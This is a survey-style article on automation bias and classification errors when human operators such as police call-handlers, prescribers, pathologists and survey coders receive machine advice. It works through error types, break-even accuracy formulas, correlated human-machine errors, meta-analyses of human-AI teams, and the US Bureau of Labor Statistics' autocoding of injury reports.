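# Machine second opinions for human operators: automation bias and errors in classification

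## What a machine second opinion is and how its errors are named

A machine second opinion is a computer's answer to a question, given as advice to a person who must also answer it. Emergency call-takers, doctors who write prescriptions, asylum registration officers and coders of survey records may all receive such advice. They turn a call, an interview, a document or a case into a category in a record, usually under a deadline. This work is a *registration task*, and the person who makes the entry and answers for it is the *operator*. Good advice can prevent a mistake that the operator would have made alone, but bad advice can lead the operator to replace a correct entry with a wrong one. Psychologists first studied this problem in industrial control rooms and cockpits, and they named the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself *automation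 bias*.

### A call to the police

In Britain, a police call-handler fills in a log while the caller is still talking. Atkins, Richardson and colleagues (2024) describe this log in *Communicating and categorising ‘kidnap’ incidents in UK police emergency calls*. The call-handler enters a location, the caller's details, a short summary, one category from a drop-down list of 80, and one of five grades for how quickly officers should respond. A dispatch officer, who has not heard the call, must then decide from the log whether to send anyone. The category matters a great deal for a kidnap because it brings in senior officers and starts a separate protocol for a life-threatening crime in progress.

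One of the calls came from a mother whose son was "apparently being threatened". She did not know where he was. Police had visited earlier that day because he had threatened to kill himself. Since then, her own mother had received messages from him saying that people were holding him and would stab him unless he paid them. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she was not sure. Her account fits a missing person, a suicide risk and a kidnap. The call-handler chose "concern for welfare". A dispatch officer then read the log, noticed that its first line looked like a kidnapping, and changed the category based on what was already recorded there.

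Atkins and colleagues studied 48 recordings. Call-handlers logged 26 of them as kidnaps from the start, and the category stood. They first logged 19 as something else, most often concern for welfare, and 3 as kidnaps that officers later moved to another category. These shares are not error rates, because the police force selected only calls that someone had at some point labelled as kidnap, so a kidnap that nobody ever recognised could not have entered the sample. The recordings do show why classification was difficult. In 40 of the 48 calls, the caller was reporting on behalf of someone else or as a witness, often with second-hand and hesitant information.

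*Re-assessing measurement error in police calls for service* (Simpson and Orosco, 2021) covers 515,155 telephone calls to the police in Chandler, Arizona. It compares the category the dispatcher first entered with the one under which the responding officer closed the case. With 109 call types grouped into 30 categories, the two entries matched in about 85% of calls. The match was 99% for alarms, 58% for domestic disturbances and 51% for assaults. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. An incident can change before the police arrive, so a correct first entry may not match the final one. A wrong first entry also counts as a match if the officer never updates the code.

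Simpson and Orosco, who have both worked as dispatchers, describe the causes in practical terms. A caller may talk for three or four minutes, and the dispatcher must quickly reduce the call to a label of one or two words because officers and the next caller are waiting. Some callers are hurt, frightened or drunk. The categories also overlap. A stranger behaving oddly in a garden could be a trespasser, a prowler, a suspicious person or somebody who needs a wellness check. Training differs between agencies, so two competent dispatchers can file the same event differently.

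### Three ways for advice to arrive

Suppose a program transcribes the mother's call and computes which category fits it best. The call-handler can receive the result at different moments, and the timing determines what they do with it.

The program can display its answer before the operator has given one. "Kidnap" then appears on the screen as a *suggestion*, a proposed category or score, and the call-handler accepts it or enters something else. An entry that differs from the suggestion is an *override*, whether it is right or wrong. Fahri Gürcan, who works in Turkey's national 112 system, argues for a milder form of this in *Operational challenges of large-scale emergency call systems* (2026), published by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA). Gürcan wants software to pick out signs of violence, distress or medical urgency during the call and present them as cues, while the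 call-handler makes the decision. The article is a proposal and reports no measurements.

Alternatively, the operator answers first, then sees the machine's answer and can revise. This records the operator's unaided answer, so anyone can see what the advice changed. In Goddard's (2012) *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, 26 British general practitioners wrote a prescription for each of 20 simulated cases, read a program's advice, and then chose a final prescription. The advice was correct in 70% of cases. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* used the same order for reading X-ray images. Participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points where it was wrong.

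In the remaining arrangement, the program shows a message, called an *alert*, only when its checks detect a sign of a particular condition or of a mistake. Prescribing software commonly works this way, warning clinicians about unsafe orders. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) studied what happens when clinicians leave error detection to such software. An operator used to warnings may take their absence to mean that the entry is fine.

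### Wrong in two directions

The classic names for the errors come from the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues. A *commission error* is a wrong entry that an operator makes by following wrong machine advice. The call-handler would have made one if the program had suggested "missing person" for the mother's call and he or she had accepted it. An *omission error* is a failure to notice or act because the machine gave no prompt. For example, the program raises no kidnap alert, and the call-handler, who might have caught the danger unaided, does not look for it. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the work, Skitka counts two different kinds of behaviour as commission errors. Some people follow the machine without checking anything else, while others check, see evidence that contradicts the machine, and follow it anyway.

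A commission error does not prove that the advice did harm, since the operator might have made the same mistake alone. Researchers therefore also count *negative consultations*, cases where the operator was right at first but changed to a wrong answer after seeing the advice. In Goddard's experiment, this happened in 5.2% of the 520 cases, while in 13.1% the participant changed a wrong prescription to a right one after seeing the advice.

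When operators see a suggestion before answering, the experimenter has to obtain their unaided answers separately for comparison. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and to do it again two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. They put the rate of negative consultation at about 7%. That figure may include some ordinary inconsistency, because an expert who judges the same image twice can give two different answers without any advice.

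All of these errors except the omission error come from following wrong advice, which is *over-reliance*. An operator can also fail by rejecting correct advice, which is *under-reliance*. If the program had suggested "kidnap" and the call-handler had kept "concern for welfare", the log would have been wrong despite the correct suggestion. When a clinician ignores helpful computer advice, Goddard calls this an error of dismissal. The older literature on automation calls over-reliance *misuse* and under-reliance *disuse*.

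Neither failure is the rule everywhere. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes participants, mostly nurses, who accepted half of the incorrect recommendations they saw. It contrasts them with 223 dermatologists in a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, who relied little on the AI and mostly trusted themselves. The tasks and professions differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that operators are naturally too trusting.

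A study can also measure both rates in the same people. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) followed teams that answered quiz-style questions with AI advisers. On average, the teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases in which they had been right at first. The second rate measures negative consultation, which is narrower than the usual count of over-reliance. But the rate of missed help rose to 64.5% when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, and teams gave up correct answers more than 10% of the time when the AIs agreed with one another on a wrong answer.

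The share of suggestions that operators accept is therefore not very informative by itself. Operators can avoid under-reliance by accepting every suggestion, or over-reliance by overriding every one, without exercising any judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of *appropriate reliance* that requires telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) concludes that a test has to measure both whether people catch the machine's errors and whether they leave its correct output alone.

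### Four numbers that describe the machine

How often an operator should follow an alert depends on the alert's quality, which four standard quantities describe. The table gives invented counts for a program that flags possible kidnappings among 10,000 calls.

| | Kidnap | Something else | All calls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| All calls | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

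*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the program flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of other cases that it does not flag, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are true cases, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 90 of 585, or about 15%.

The last figure surprises most people who meet it for the first time. A program that finds nine kidnaps in ten and clears 95% of the other calls is nevertheless wrong in 11 of every 13 alerts, simply because the other calls are so numerous. In symbols, with sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and base rate *b*:

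positive predictive value = *s b* / (*s b* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*))

With the same program and a base rate of 10%, the positive predictive value rises to 67%. So a control room needs to know its own base rate, as well as the vendor's figures for sensitivity and specificity, to work out how many of its alerts will be false. The table also shows why a high override rate need not mean stubbornness. A call-handler who dismissed every alert would be right 495 times out of 585, but would also dismiss 90 kidnaps. Omission errors can occur in the 10 kidnaps that the program did not flag.

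### From control rooms to public offices

Much of this research starts from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses process plants and flight decks where designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to people. Operators then had to monitor a system that had been installed because it did the job better than they did, and take over when it failed, using skills that had faded from lack of use. Bainbridge noted that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The classic remedy was to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also argued that operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than those who work out the actions themselves, and get no practice in thinking. In one study she cited, a computer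 aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

The term automation bias, which Bainbridge did not use, came out of aviation research in the 1990s, from a group around Kathleen Mosier at NASA's Ames Research Center and Skitka at the University of Illinois at Chicago. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) used it in the subtitle of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, three years before the paper to which Goddard credits it. In August 1996, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) were still writing of a "possible" bias in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*. After experiments with pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, described it as a mental shortcut in which people take the machine's cue and skip the careful search and thought they would otherwise have given the matter.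 Medicine had similar findings by 1999, when Friedman and colleagues tested two diagnostic programs on clinicians. As Goddard recounts, the programs led clinicians to add the correct diagnosis to their lists in 12% of cases and to drop it in 6%. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* notes that evidence from public administration was missing until recently. The first results from that field do not simply repeat those from aviation. In three studies by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, participants were no more likely to follow a numerical prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert, and the civil servants in the third study were less likely to follow the algorithm. Because those studies compared two sources of advice, they do not show how often an official given a wrong prediction would have decided correctly without it.

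## When a person and a machine together make fewer errors

Advice changes the number of wrong entries through the machine's accuracy and through what operators do with its right and wrong answers. Write *a* for the share of cases in which the machine's suggestion is right. In those cases the operator's final entry is right with probability *p*₁. Where the suggestion is wrong, the operator still arrives at the right entry with probability *p*₀. Every case belongs to one group or the other, so

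joint accuracy = *a* *p*₁ + (1 − *a*) *p*₀

Advice helps only if this exceeds *h*, the operator's accuracy without advice. As long as *p*₁ is larger than *p*₀, the machine must therefore satisfy

*a* > (*h* − *p*₀) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

If an operator is right in 80% of cases alone, 92% after a right suggestion and 45% after a wrong one, the machine's break-even accuracy is (0.80 − 0.45) / (0.92 − 0.45), or about 74.5%. A machine that is right 70% of the time would lower the operator's accuracy to 77.9%, while one that is right 80% of the time would raise it to 82.6%.

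A machine can be somewhat less accurate than the operator and still be worth consulting, because the operator rejects some of its mistakes. In *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026), seven orthopaedic specialists looked for spinal fractures in 12 X-rays and then saw advice that the experimenters had set to be 78% accurate, which was below the specialists' own average. Their accuracy still rose by about 9 percentage points, though the size of the gain is uncertain because there were so few specialists and images.

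The break-even point is sensitive to *p*₀. If the operator in the example recovered from only 30% of wrong suggestions instead of 45%, the machine would have to be right in about 81% of cases to break even, and a machine exactly as accurate as the operator would slightly increase errors. If the operator recovered from 60%, a machine accuracy of 63% would be enough.

*p*₀ may fall when the machine improves, because operators may check a better machine less and the errors it still makes may be harder to spot. Suppose a control room replaces a program that is 80% accurate with one that is 85% accurate, and *p*₀ drops from 0.45 to 0.20. Joint accuracy then falls from 82.6% to 81.2%.

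### Counting what the advice repaired and what it spoiled

A low *p*₀ may only reflect hard cases that the operator would have got wrong anyway. To find out, a study has to measure unaided accuracy separately on the cases where the machine is right (*h*₁) and where it is wrong (*h*₀). The effect of the advice is then

change in accuracy = *a* (*p*₁ − *h*₁) − (1 − *a*) (*h*₀ − *p*₀)

In two hypothetical offices, the machine and the unaided operators are each right in 80% of cases, and the machine's advice raises the operators' accuracy to 82.6%. In the first office, unaided operators are equally accurate whether the machine is right or wrong. Per 1,000 entries, the advice adds 96 correct ones where the machine is right and removes 70 where it is wrong. In the second office, unaided operators get 87.5% right where the machine is right but only 50% where it is wrong. There the advice adds 36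 correct entries and removes 10. The first office should work on how its staff handle wrong suggestions. The second would gain little from that and should look for a machine that errs on different cases.

Cabitza and his co-authors made this count directly by recording whether the initial answer, the advice and the final answer were each right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. They studied more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic studies with simulated advice. The average net gain was small, at 3.5 percentage points in their pooled analysis, though their abstract gives 2.

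Some studies instead compare two rates. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) takes the share of initially wrong diagnoses that physicians corrected and subtracts the share of initially correct ones that they overturned. The difference was positive for every specialist. But the two shares have different denominators, so accuracy can fall even when the difference is positive. A doctor who starts out right in 90 of 100 cases, corrects 30% of the errors and overturns 5% of the correct answers gains 3 correct diagnoses and loses 4.5. The problem matters less where initial accuracy is low, as it was for the very rare diseases, where the study found the largest improvement.

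A single accuracy figure also counts all mistakes equally. In the invented example of 10,000 emergency calls with 100 kidnaps, a program that never raised an alert would be 99% accurate. For rare and serious categories, it is better to apply the formula once to the true cases, using sensitivity in place of *a*, and once to the other cases, using specificity. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* reports the two measures separately. Across 23 studies, clinicians' pooled sensitivity was 0.66 alone and 0.79 with AI, and their specificity was 0.82 alone and 0.87 with AI, but the review describes the overall improvement as statistically non-significant.

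### When both make the same mistake

An operator who chooses between their own answer and the machine's will be wrong whenever both answers are wrong, however well they judge the machine's advice. The share of such cases is therefore the lowest error rate the operator can reach by choosing between the two. If the errors are independent, that share is the product of the two error rates. For example, an operator and a machine that each err in 20% of cases would both be wrong in 4%.

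Errors are rarely independent, since a garbled call or a vague document is hard for everyone. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the general expression. With error rates *e*ₕ for the human and *e*ₘ for the machine, and a correlation ρ between the two parties' errors,

both wrong = *e*ₕ*e*ₘ + ρ √[*e*ₕ(1 − *e*ₕ) *e*ₘ(1 − *e*ₘ)]

The table applies it to 1,000 cases in which each party errs 200 times.

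| | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Overlapping errors (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both right | 640 | 720 |
| Only the operator right | 160 | 80 |
| Only the machine right | 160 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 120 |

An operator who always chose the correct answer when operator and machine disagreed would be right in 96% of cases if their errors were independent and 88% if they overlapped. The overlap also halves the number of cases in which the machine could correct the operator, from 160 to 80.

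Overlap also makes agreement weaker evidence. When there are only two categories, a person and a machine that are both wrong must have chosen the same answer. An answer they agree on is right 94% of the time if their errors are independent, but 86% of the time with the overlap in the table. Someone who treats the machine's agreement as independent confirmation will be too confident and may stop looking. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) discusses it in the context of people working with AI.

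In *Coding Text Answers to Open-ended Questions*, He and Schonlau (2021) tested whether people and statistical models had difficulty with the same real survey answers. They used three sets of answers, one Dutch and two German, that two people had each coded into between 4 and 10 categories. An expert or a group discussion had settled the disagreements. They trained two kinds of model on part of each set and compared the models' errors with the coders' on the rest. The models were less accurate than the people.

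The models and the human coders tended to have difficulty with the same answers. He and Schonlau sorted the answers by how likely the models were to miscode them, divided the list into about 30 groups, and compared error rates across the groups. The correlation between a model's error rates and a human coder's ranged from 0.31 to 0.89, while the correlation between the two human coders' error rates ranged from 0.29 to 0.65. A model's pattern of errors therefore resembled a person's about as much as another person's did. The two models had nearly identical patterns, with correlations of at least 0.95, and He and Schonlau concluded that adding a second model would be pointless.

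These correlations cannot go into the formula above because they compare averages over groups of answers, which smooths out much of the chance variation in single cases, and because the groups were based on the models' own error estimates. The models were also simple and looked for words and pairs of words. When a Dutch respondent wrote "stay home", a phrase missing from the training answers, both models fell back on a default category, while the human coders understood it and coded it correctly. So although people and models tended to find the same answers difficult, people could still catch some of the models' errors.

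Even with newer language models, the overlap between human and machine errors varies widely by task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared GPT-5's forecasts with people's. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. Byun and Wilder also tried prompts meant to make the model's errors differ from people's. The correlation turned negative in only one case, when the prompt asked for contrarian reasoning about the experiments. That prompt made the model's own forecasts worse, but combining them with the human forecasts gave a slightly better result than combining the model's original forecasts with the human ones.

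*Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a comparison of medical professionals and five language models on more than 2,100 written cases. People often got the diagnosis right when the models failed, and vice versa. Groups that mixed people and models were more accurate than groups of either alone, especially on open-ended questions with many possible answers. However, the researchers combined the answers in a simulation, so no doctor had to decide whether to accept a model's diagnosis. The result shows how much correct information people and models have between them, but not how much of it a reviewing doctor would use.

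### Better than the person, or better than either

Researchers use two standards to judge how well a person and a machine work together. *Augmentation* means that the pair does better than the person alone, and *synergy* means that it does better than either one alone. In the worked example, the operator is 80% accurate alone, and adding a machine with 90% accuracy would produce a joint accuracy of 87.3%. This is augmentation but not synergy, because the machine would make fewer errors if it made every entry itself.

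The right comparison depends on the realistic alternative. If the law or the nature of the work requires a person to decide, comparing assisted decisions with the person's unassisted ones shows whether to provide advice. If an office could let the program file some entries by itself, it also needs to compare assisted decisions with the program's own.

In the best-known synthesis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared human-AI combinations with people alone and with either the person or the AI, whichever did better alone. They collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and expressed each as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two by 0.23. The shortfall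 was 0.27 on tasks where participants chose from a fixed set of options, as operators do in registration.

Much depended on which party was stronger. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both, with a *g* of 0.46. Where the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and her co-authors illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

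| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the person's and the machine's errors had been independent, always choosing the correct answer when either gave it would have produced about 88% accuracy on the hotel reviews and 95% on the birds. The people classifying birds came much closer to that limit. Vaccaro and her co-authors hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. The experiments they collected varied so widely that the averages cannot predict the result in any particular office.

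Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. In October 2026 the same team published a successor in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), which covers only generative systems and draws on almost entirely different studies. Its 1,955 results from 420 papers show the same pattern. Combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. The shortfall comes from the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments.

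AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this synthesis, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. Its results also mix accuracy with speed and creative quality. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can be a sign of selective publication. The agreement with the 2024 result still has some value, but a *g* of 0.53 does not correspond to any particular reduction in wrong entries.

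Clinical evidence is thinner than the number of publications suggests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies up to June 2025, only two of which could support a pooled estimate of diagnostic accuracy. The estimate was 1.59 times the accuracy of clinicians alone, but its confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is consistent with both a large harm and a large benefit. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a broader analysis of 52 clinical studies by Liu and colleagues found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, according to the abstract in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*. This fits the break-even formula,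 in which advice can more easily help people whose unaided accuracy is lower.

### When the machine is the more accurate party

On decision tasks in the 2026 synthesis, AI alone did significantly better than people alone. Many offices will therefore have to ask whether the operator's review improves the machine's output. It does so only if

(1 − *a*) *p*₀ > *a* (1 − *p*₁)

The left side is the share of cases in which the operator corrects a machine error, and the right side is the share in which the operator replaces a correct suggestion with a wrong answer.

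This condition becomes harder to meet as machines improve. Suppose operators wrongly override just 2% of correct suggestions. If the machine is right 90% of the time, they must repair 18% of its errors to break even. At 95% accuracy they must repair 38%, and at 98% accuracy they must repair 98%. Operators who wrongly override 8% of correct suggestions, as in the worked example, cannot improve on a machine that is 95% accurate, because they would add 76 errors in every 1,000 entries and the machine would have made only 50 for them to repair. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which reviews this literature, similarly concludes that where AI already outperforms people on decisions that researchers can score, human involvement has repeatedly made results worse unless someone designed the collaboration carefully.

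An operator who is less accurate than the machine overall can still help if they do well on the cases the machine gets wrong. They may do so because they have evidence the machine lacks. If a program classifies the mother's call from a transcript, the call-handler can hear her hesitate and can ask who received the messages and when. A reviewer who later reads only the transcript can do neither. Extra evidence is not always necessary, though, since the dispatch officer corrected that call's category from the log alone.

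Operators also need to know where the machine tends to fail. Byun and Wilder show mathematically why this is so important. A person who knows exactly how the machine's answers relate to the truth can benefit from any new information in them. A person who knows only that the answers are somewhat informative has no such guarantee. In their model, which treats answers as numerical estimates, an improvement is certain only if

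γ < δ × (the share of variation in the person's own estimates that is noise)

Here γ is the most error that the person and the machine might share, and δ is the weakest that the link between the machine's answers and the truth might be. When their errors are independent or tend to be opposite, any reliable link is enough for the machine to help. When their errors overlap, the machine must be better or the person must be a poorer judge to begin with, though poor judgment is not a good reason to keep the person as a check.

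An office can reduce this uncertainty by comparing past suggestions with confirmed outcomes, category by category. Most of the effort goes into confirming the outcomes. For police calls this may be impossible in many cases, because the closing code is only another officer's classification. An overall accuracy figure from the vendor is a poor substitute, since the call-handler cannot tell from it whether the program's weak category is kidnap or noise complaints.

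In the 2024 synthesis, neither displaying the machine's confidence nor explaining its reasons made a significant difference to augmentation or synergy. *AutoAnalysis* associates explanations with larger gains over people alone, but it tested many such factors without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the studies that offered explanations may have differed in other ways.

The work could also be divided, with the program filing the entries it is sure of and sending the rest to a person, as He and Schonlau recommend for survey coding. This would prevent the operator from introducing errors into the easy entries, but also from catching the program's confident mistakes. In the 2024 synthesis, only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task in advance, and their average advantage over the better party, 0.22, was not statistically significant. The 2026 synthesis found better results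 where people and AI divided the work, but it did not show that the division was the cause either. The answers that a model finds hard are often hard for people too, so an office cannot assume that its coders will be as accurate on the referred cases as they are on average. It has to test whether they are more accurate than the machine on those cases.

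## Suggested codes shown before the operator chooses

A program can show the operator the most likely codes and still leave the choice to them. The operator then starts from a short list instead of an empty field and a code book. Offices that code survey answers, injury reports and medical notes have tested this arrangement more thoroughly than most, because their classifications have hundreds or thousands of codes, too many for anyone to remember.

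### From free text to a short list

Alexander Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* gives a typical case from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual survey of employers. A "sanitation worker" slipped while mopping a gym floor and fractured an arm. From the employer's short description, the coder must assign codes for the occupation (janitor), the nature of the injury (fracture), the body part (arm), the event (a fall from slipping) and the source (the floor). There are about 800 codes for occupation and 1,400 for source, according to Measure's *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives*.

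Simple rules classify such text poorly. A rule that assigned the janitor code to every job title containing "janitor" would miss this worker. In 2011 the survey collected 10,325 cases of injured janitors and cleaners under more than 2,000 different job titles, and over 80% of those cases had a title containing neither "janitor" nor "cleaner".

The Bureau therefore uses a *classifier*, a program that learns from cases people have already coded. Its first version broke each text into words and pairs of neighbouring words and added facts such as the employer's industry. In training, it learned a weight for every combination of feature and code, so that "mopping" might count heavily towards janitor and hardly at all towards nurse. For a new case, the program adds up the weights for each code to get a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

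probability of code *y* = exp(score of *y*) / sum of exp(score) over all codes

If only three codes existed and their scores were 3, 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. In 2018 the Bureau switched to neural networks, which compute the scores differently. *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024) gives examples that the older method struggled with, such as the misspelling "lansaper" and the difference between a man falling on a car and a car falling on a man.

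A coding aid sorts the codes by probability and displays the top few, with or without the probabilities. The operator picks one or searches the full classification. Searching takes more work than clicking a suggestion, because the operator has to think of other terms, type them and read the results. It therefore matters how often the first suggestion is right and how often the list includes the right code at all. An operator who never searches cannot be right more often than the list includes the right code.

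### Which cases reach a person

At first, people at the Bureau coded every report. The initial coding of about 300,000 reports a year took an estimated 25,000 hours, and some errors remained after review. To compare people with the program, the Bureau needed a better reference than the codes on file. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) describes how the Bureau built one. Coding experts in its regional offices recoded 1,000 cases without seeing the original codes or discussing their choices. Each case went to three experts, all from different regions. The table shows how often the Bureau's manual process and the program matched the resulting expert standard.

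| Field | Manual process | Program |
|---|---:|---:|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 74.3% |
| Nature of injury | 82.0% | 88.2% |
| Part of body | 84.6% | 87.4% |
| Event | 52.2% | 61.7% |
| Source | 62.7% | 65.8% |

The program did better than the manual process on every field, even though that process included regional and national reviewers and automatic checks as well as the first coder. With 1,000 cases, each figure has a margin of error of two to three points, so the program's leads on part of body and source are less certain than the others.

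The standard is imperfect. The experts agreed with one another only 70.4% of the time on average, partly because some reports have no single right code. The job title "firefighter/paramedic" fits two occupations, and even a careful coder cannot tell which one the employer meant. The choice of standard also affects the results. In Measure's earlier comparison, trained coders scored only 64.4% on occupation, but the standard there was the code originally on file, so a coder who corrected an old mistake was marked wrong.

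The Bureau lets the program assign a code only when its probability exceeds a threshold, and people code the rest. To find the best threshold, Measure proposes trying every value from 0 to 100%, combining the program's codes above it with human codes below it, and comparing each mixture with the expert standard. This works well if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that codes given an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. Measure found that the program's probabilities were roughly calibrated.

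An invented split of the occupation results shows how such a rule can outperform both parties. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 cases lie above the threshold.

| | Program right | People right |
|---|---:|---:|
| 700 cases above the threshold | 617 | 546 |
| 300 cases below the threshold | 126 | 137 |
| All 1,000 cases | 743 | 683 |

If the program codes the upper group and people code the lower one, 754 entries are correct, which is 71 more than when people code everything but only 11 more than when the program does. If people were right in 120 of the lower cases instead of 137, sending those cases to them would give six fewer correct entries than having the program code everything.

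Routing also changes the quality of the suggestions that operators see. The program is 74% accurate overall, but its first choice would be right in only 42% of the 300 referred cases. Coders working alone would be right in about 46% of them. Suppose the office displayed the program's first choice, and coders entered the right code in 80% of cases where the suggestion was right. Their accuracy on the referred cases would rise to 51% if they also entered the right code in 30% of cases where the suggestion was wrong, but fall to 42% if they did so in only 15%.

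According to Oh, the Bureau at first used the program only to review codes, then gradually expanded its role. In 2014 the program assigned 26% of occupation codes and no other codes. By 2016 it assigned 75% of occupation codes but no more than a quarter of event or source codes, where its accuracy was lowest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*, last updated in April 2025, reports that the program assigned about 85% of all codes for 2019, 92% for 2021–22 and 81% for 2023.

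The dip in 2023 followed a change of classification, for which the Bureau had to translate its old training cases into the new codes. Some did not translate cleanly. In 2020 it had sent every report mentioning "covid" or "corona" to people, because the program had never learned from such cases. A threshold does not reliably catch cases this new, because the program bases its probabilities on past cases and may give the wrong code a high probability. Measure's precaution is to set aside a sample of cases for people to code and to continually reassess the program against them.

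### What to put on the screen

The Bureau also considered showing suggestions to its human coders, and Kaplan (2021), in *Submission of Materials for the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses (SOII)*, proposed an experiment to test the idea. The plan is probably older than its 2021 date, since the file name in the online record, Kaplan's *Note to Reviewer*, ends in "4 15 15". Kaplan found no earlier research that directly tested how suggested codes affect a task this complex.

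The plan called for 1,260 online workers, each of whom would choose job titles for 24 fictional injured employees from lists of ten. Sixty would see no suggestions. The other 1,200 would see three suggested titles and be divided into 12 equal groups, one for each combination of three choices about the display:

- **Framing.** The instructions describe the program either as highly accurate or as still in testing and liable to make mistakes.
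- **Probability information.** The screen shows a probability beside each title, announces that the titles are ranked, or gives no information about their quality.
- **Timing.** The suggestions appear before the worker chooses, or afterwards with a chance to revise.

Kaplan planned to make half the suggestion sets ambiguous, with similar titles and probabilities averaging 36.5%, 30.5% and 25.5%. The other half would have one clear top suggestion, at about 81%. In half the cases, the program's ranking would contradict what the description implied, for example by giving "firefighter" a low probability for someone who spends the day putting out fires. Kaplan also planned to measure accuracy, time, confidence and perceived difficulty.

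No results appear to have been published, and the design had limits. The workers were stand-ins, because the Bureau had few coders and feared that any who disliked an early version would never try the suggestions again. Cases with a full job description always came before cases without one, so the effect of missing detail would have been hard to separate from the effects of practice and fatigue. Every set of three suggestions contained the right answer, so the experiment could not show what people do when the right code is missing from the list.

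*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 18 medical graduates and senior medical students marked the medical terms in hospital notes and gave each one a label from a vocabulary of more than 400,000. Five had only a search box. Six also saw ten suggested labels for every term they marked, and a right label was among them 83% of the time. The other seven saw suggestions from which the experimenters had removed the right label for a quarter of the less obvious terms.

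Suggestions cut the median time per label from six seconds to three and did not significantly change the share of terms that participants labelled correctly. Participants were also good at noticing when the list was inadequate. They searched further for only 17% of the terms for which it contained a correct label, but for 82% to 85% of the terms on which the program normally failed.

Participants did worse on terms that the program would normally have handled but whose correct label the experimenters had removed. With these terms, they searched only 73% of the time, and they marked and labelled 53% correctly, compared with 76% in the other two groups. Some chose a related label, such as "ultrasonography" for an "echo" that should have been "echocardiogram". Participants seem to have considered whether the program should be able to handle a term, as well as whether the labels on the screen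 fitted. This is an example of the problem a better machine can create, because its remaining errors occur where operators have learned to expect none.

In a second stage, Levy and colleagues also showed one group a flag marking each proposed label as high-confidence or low-confidence. Of the high-confidence labels, 90% were right, compared with 70% of the low-confidence ones. The flags had no noticeable effect on how often participants corrected wrong labels, and some participants said they had paid little attention to them. With only five people in the group, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but it does show that accurate warnings can fail to change what experts do.

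### Faster coding and closer agreement

Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2025), in *OPERAS decision support system versus manual job coding*, tested suggested codes on five professional French coders with between six months and 15 years of experience. OPERAS takes a job description and proposes three codes for the occupation and three for the employer's sector, each with an estimated chance of being correct. The coders coded 326 job descriptions in a spreadsheet and another 326, matched in difficulty, with OPERAS. Three started with OPERAS and two with the spreadsheet.

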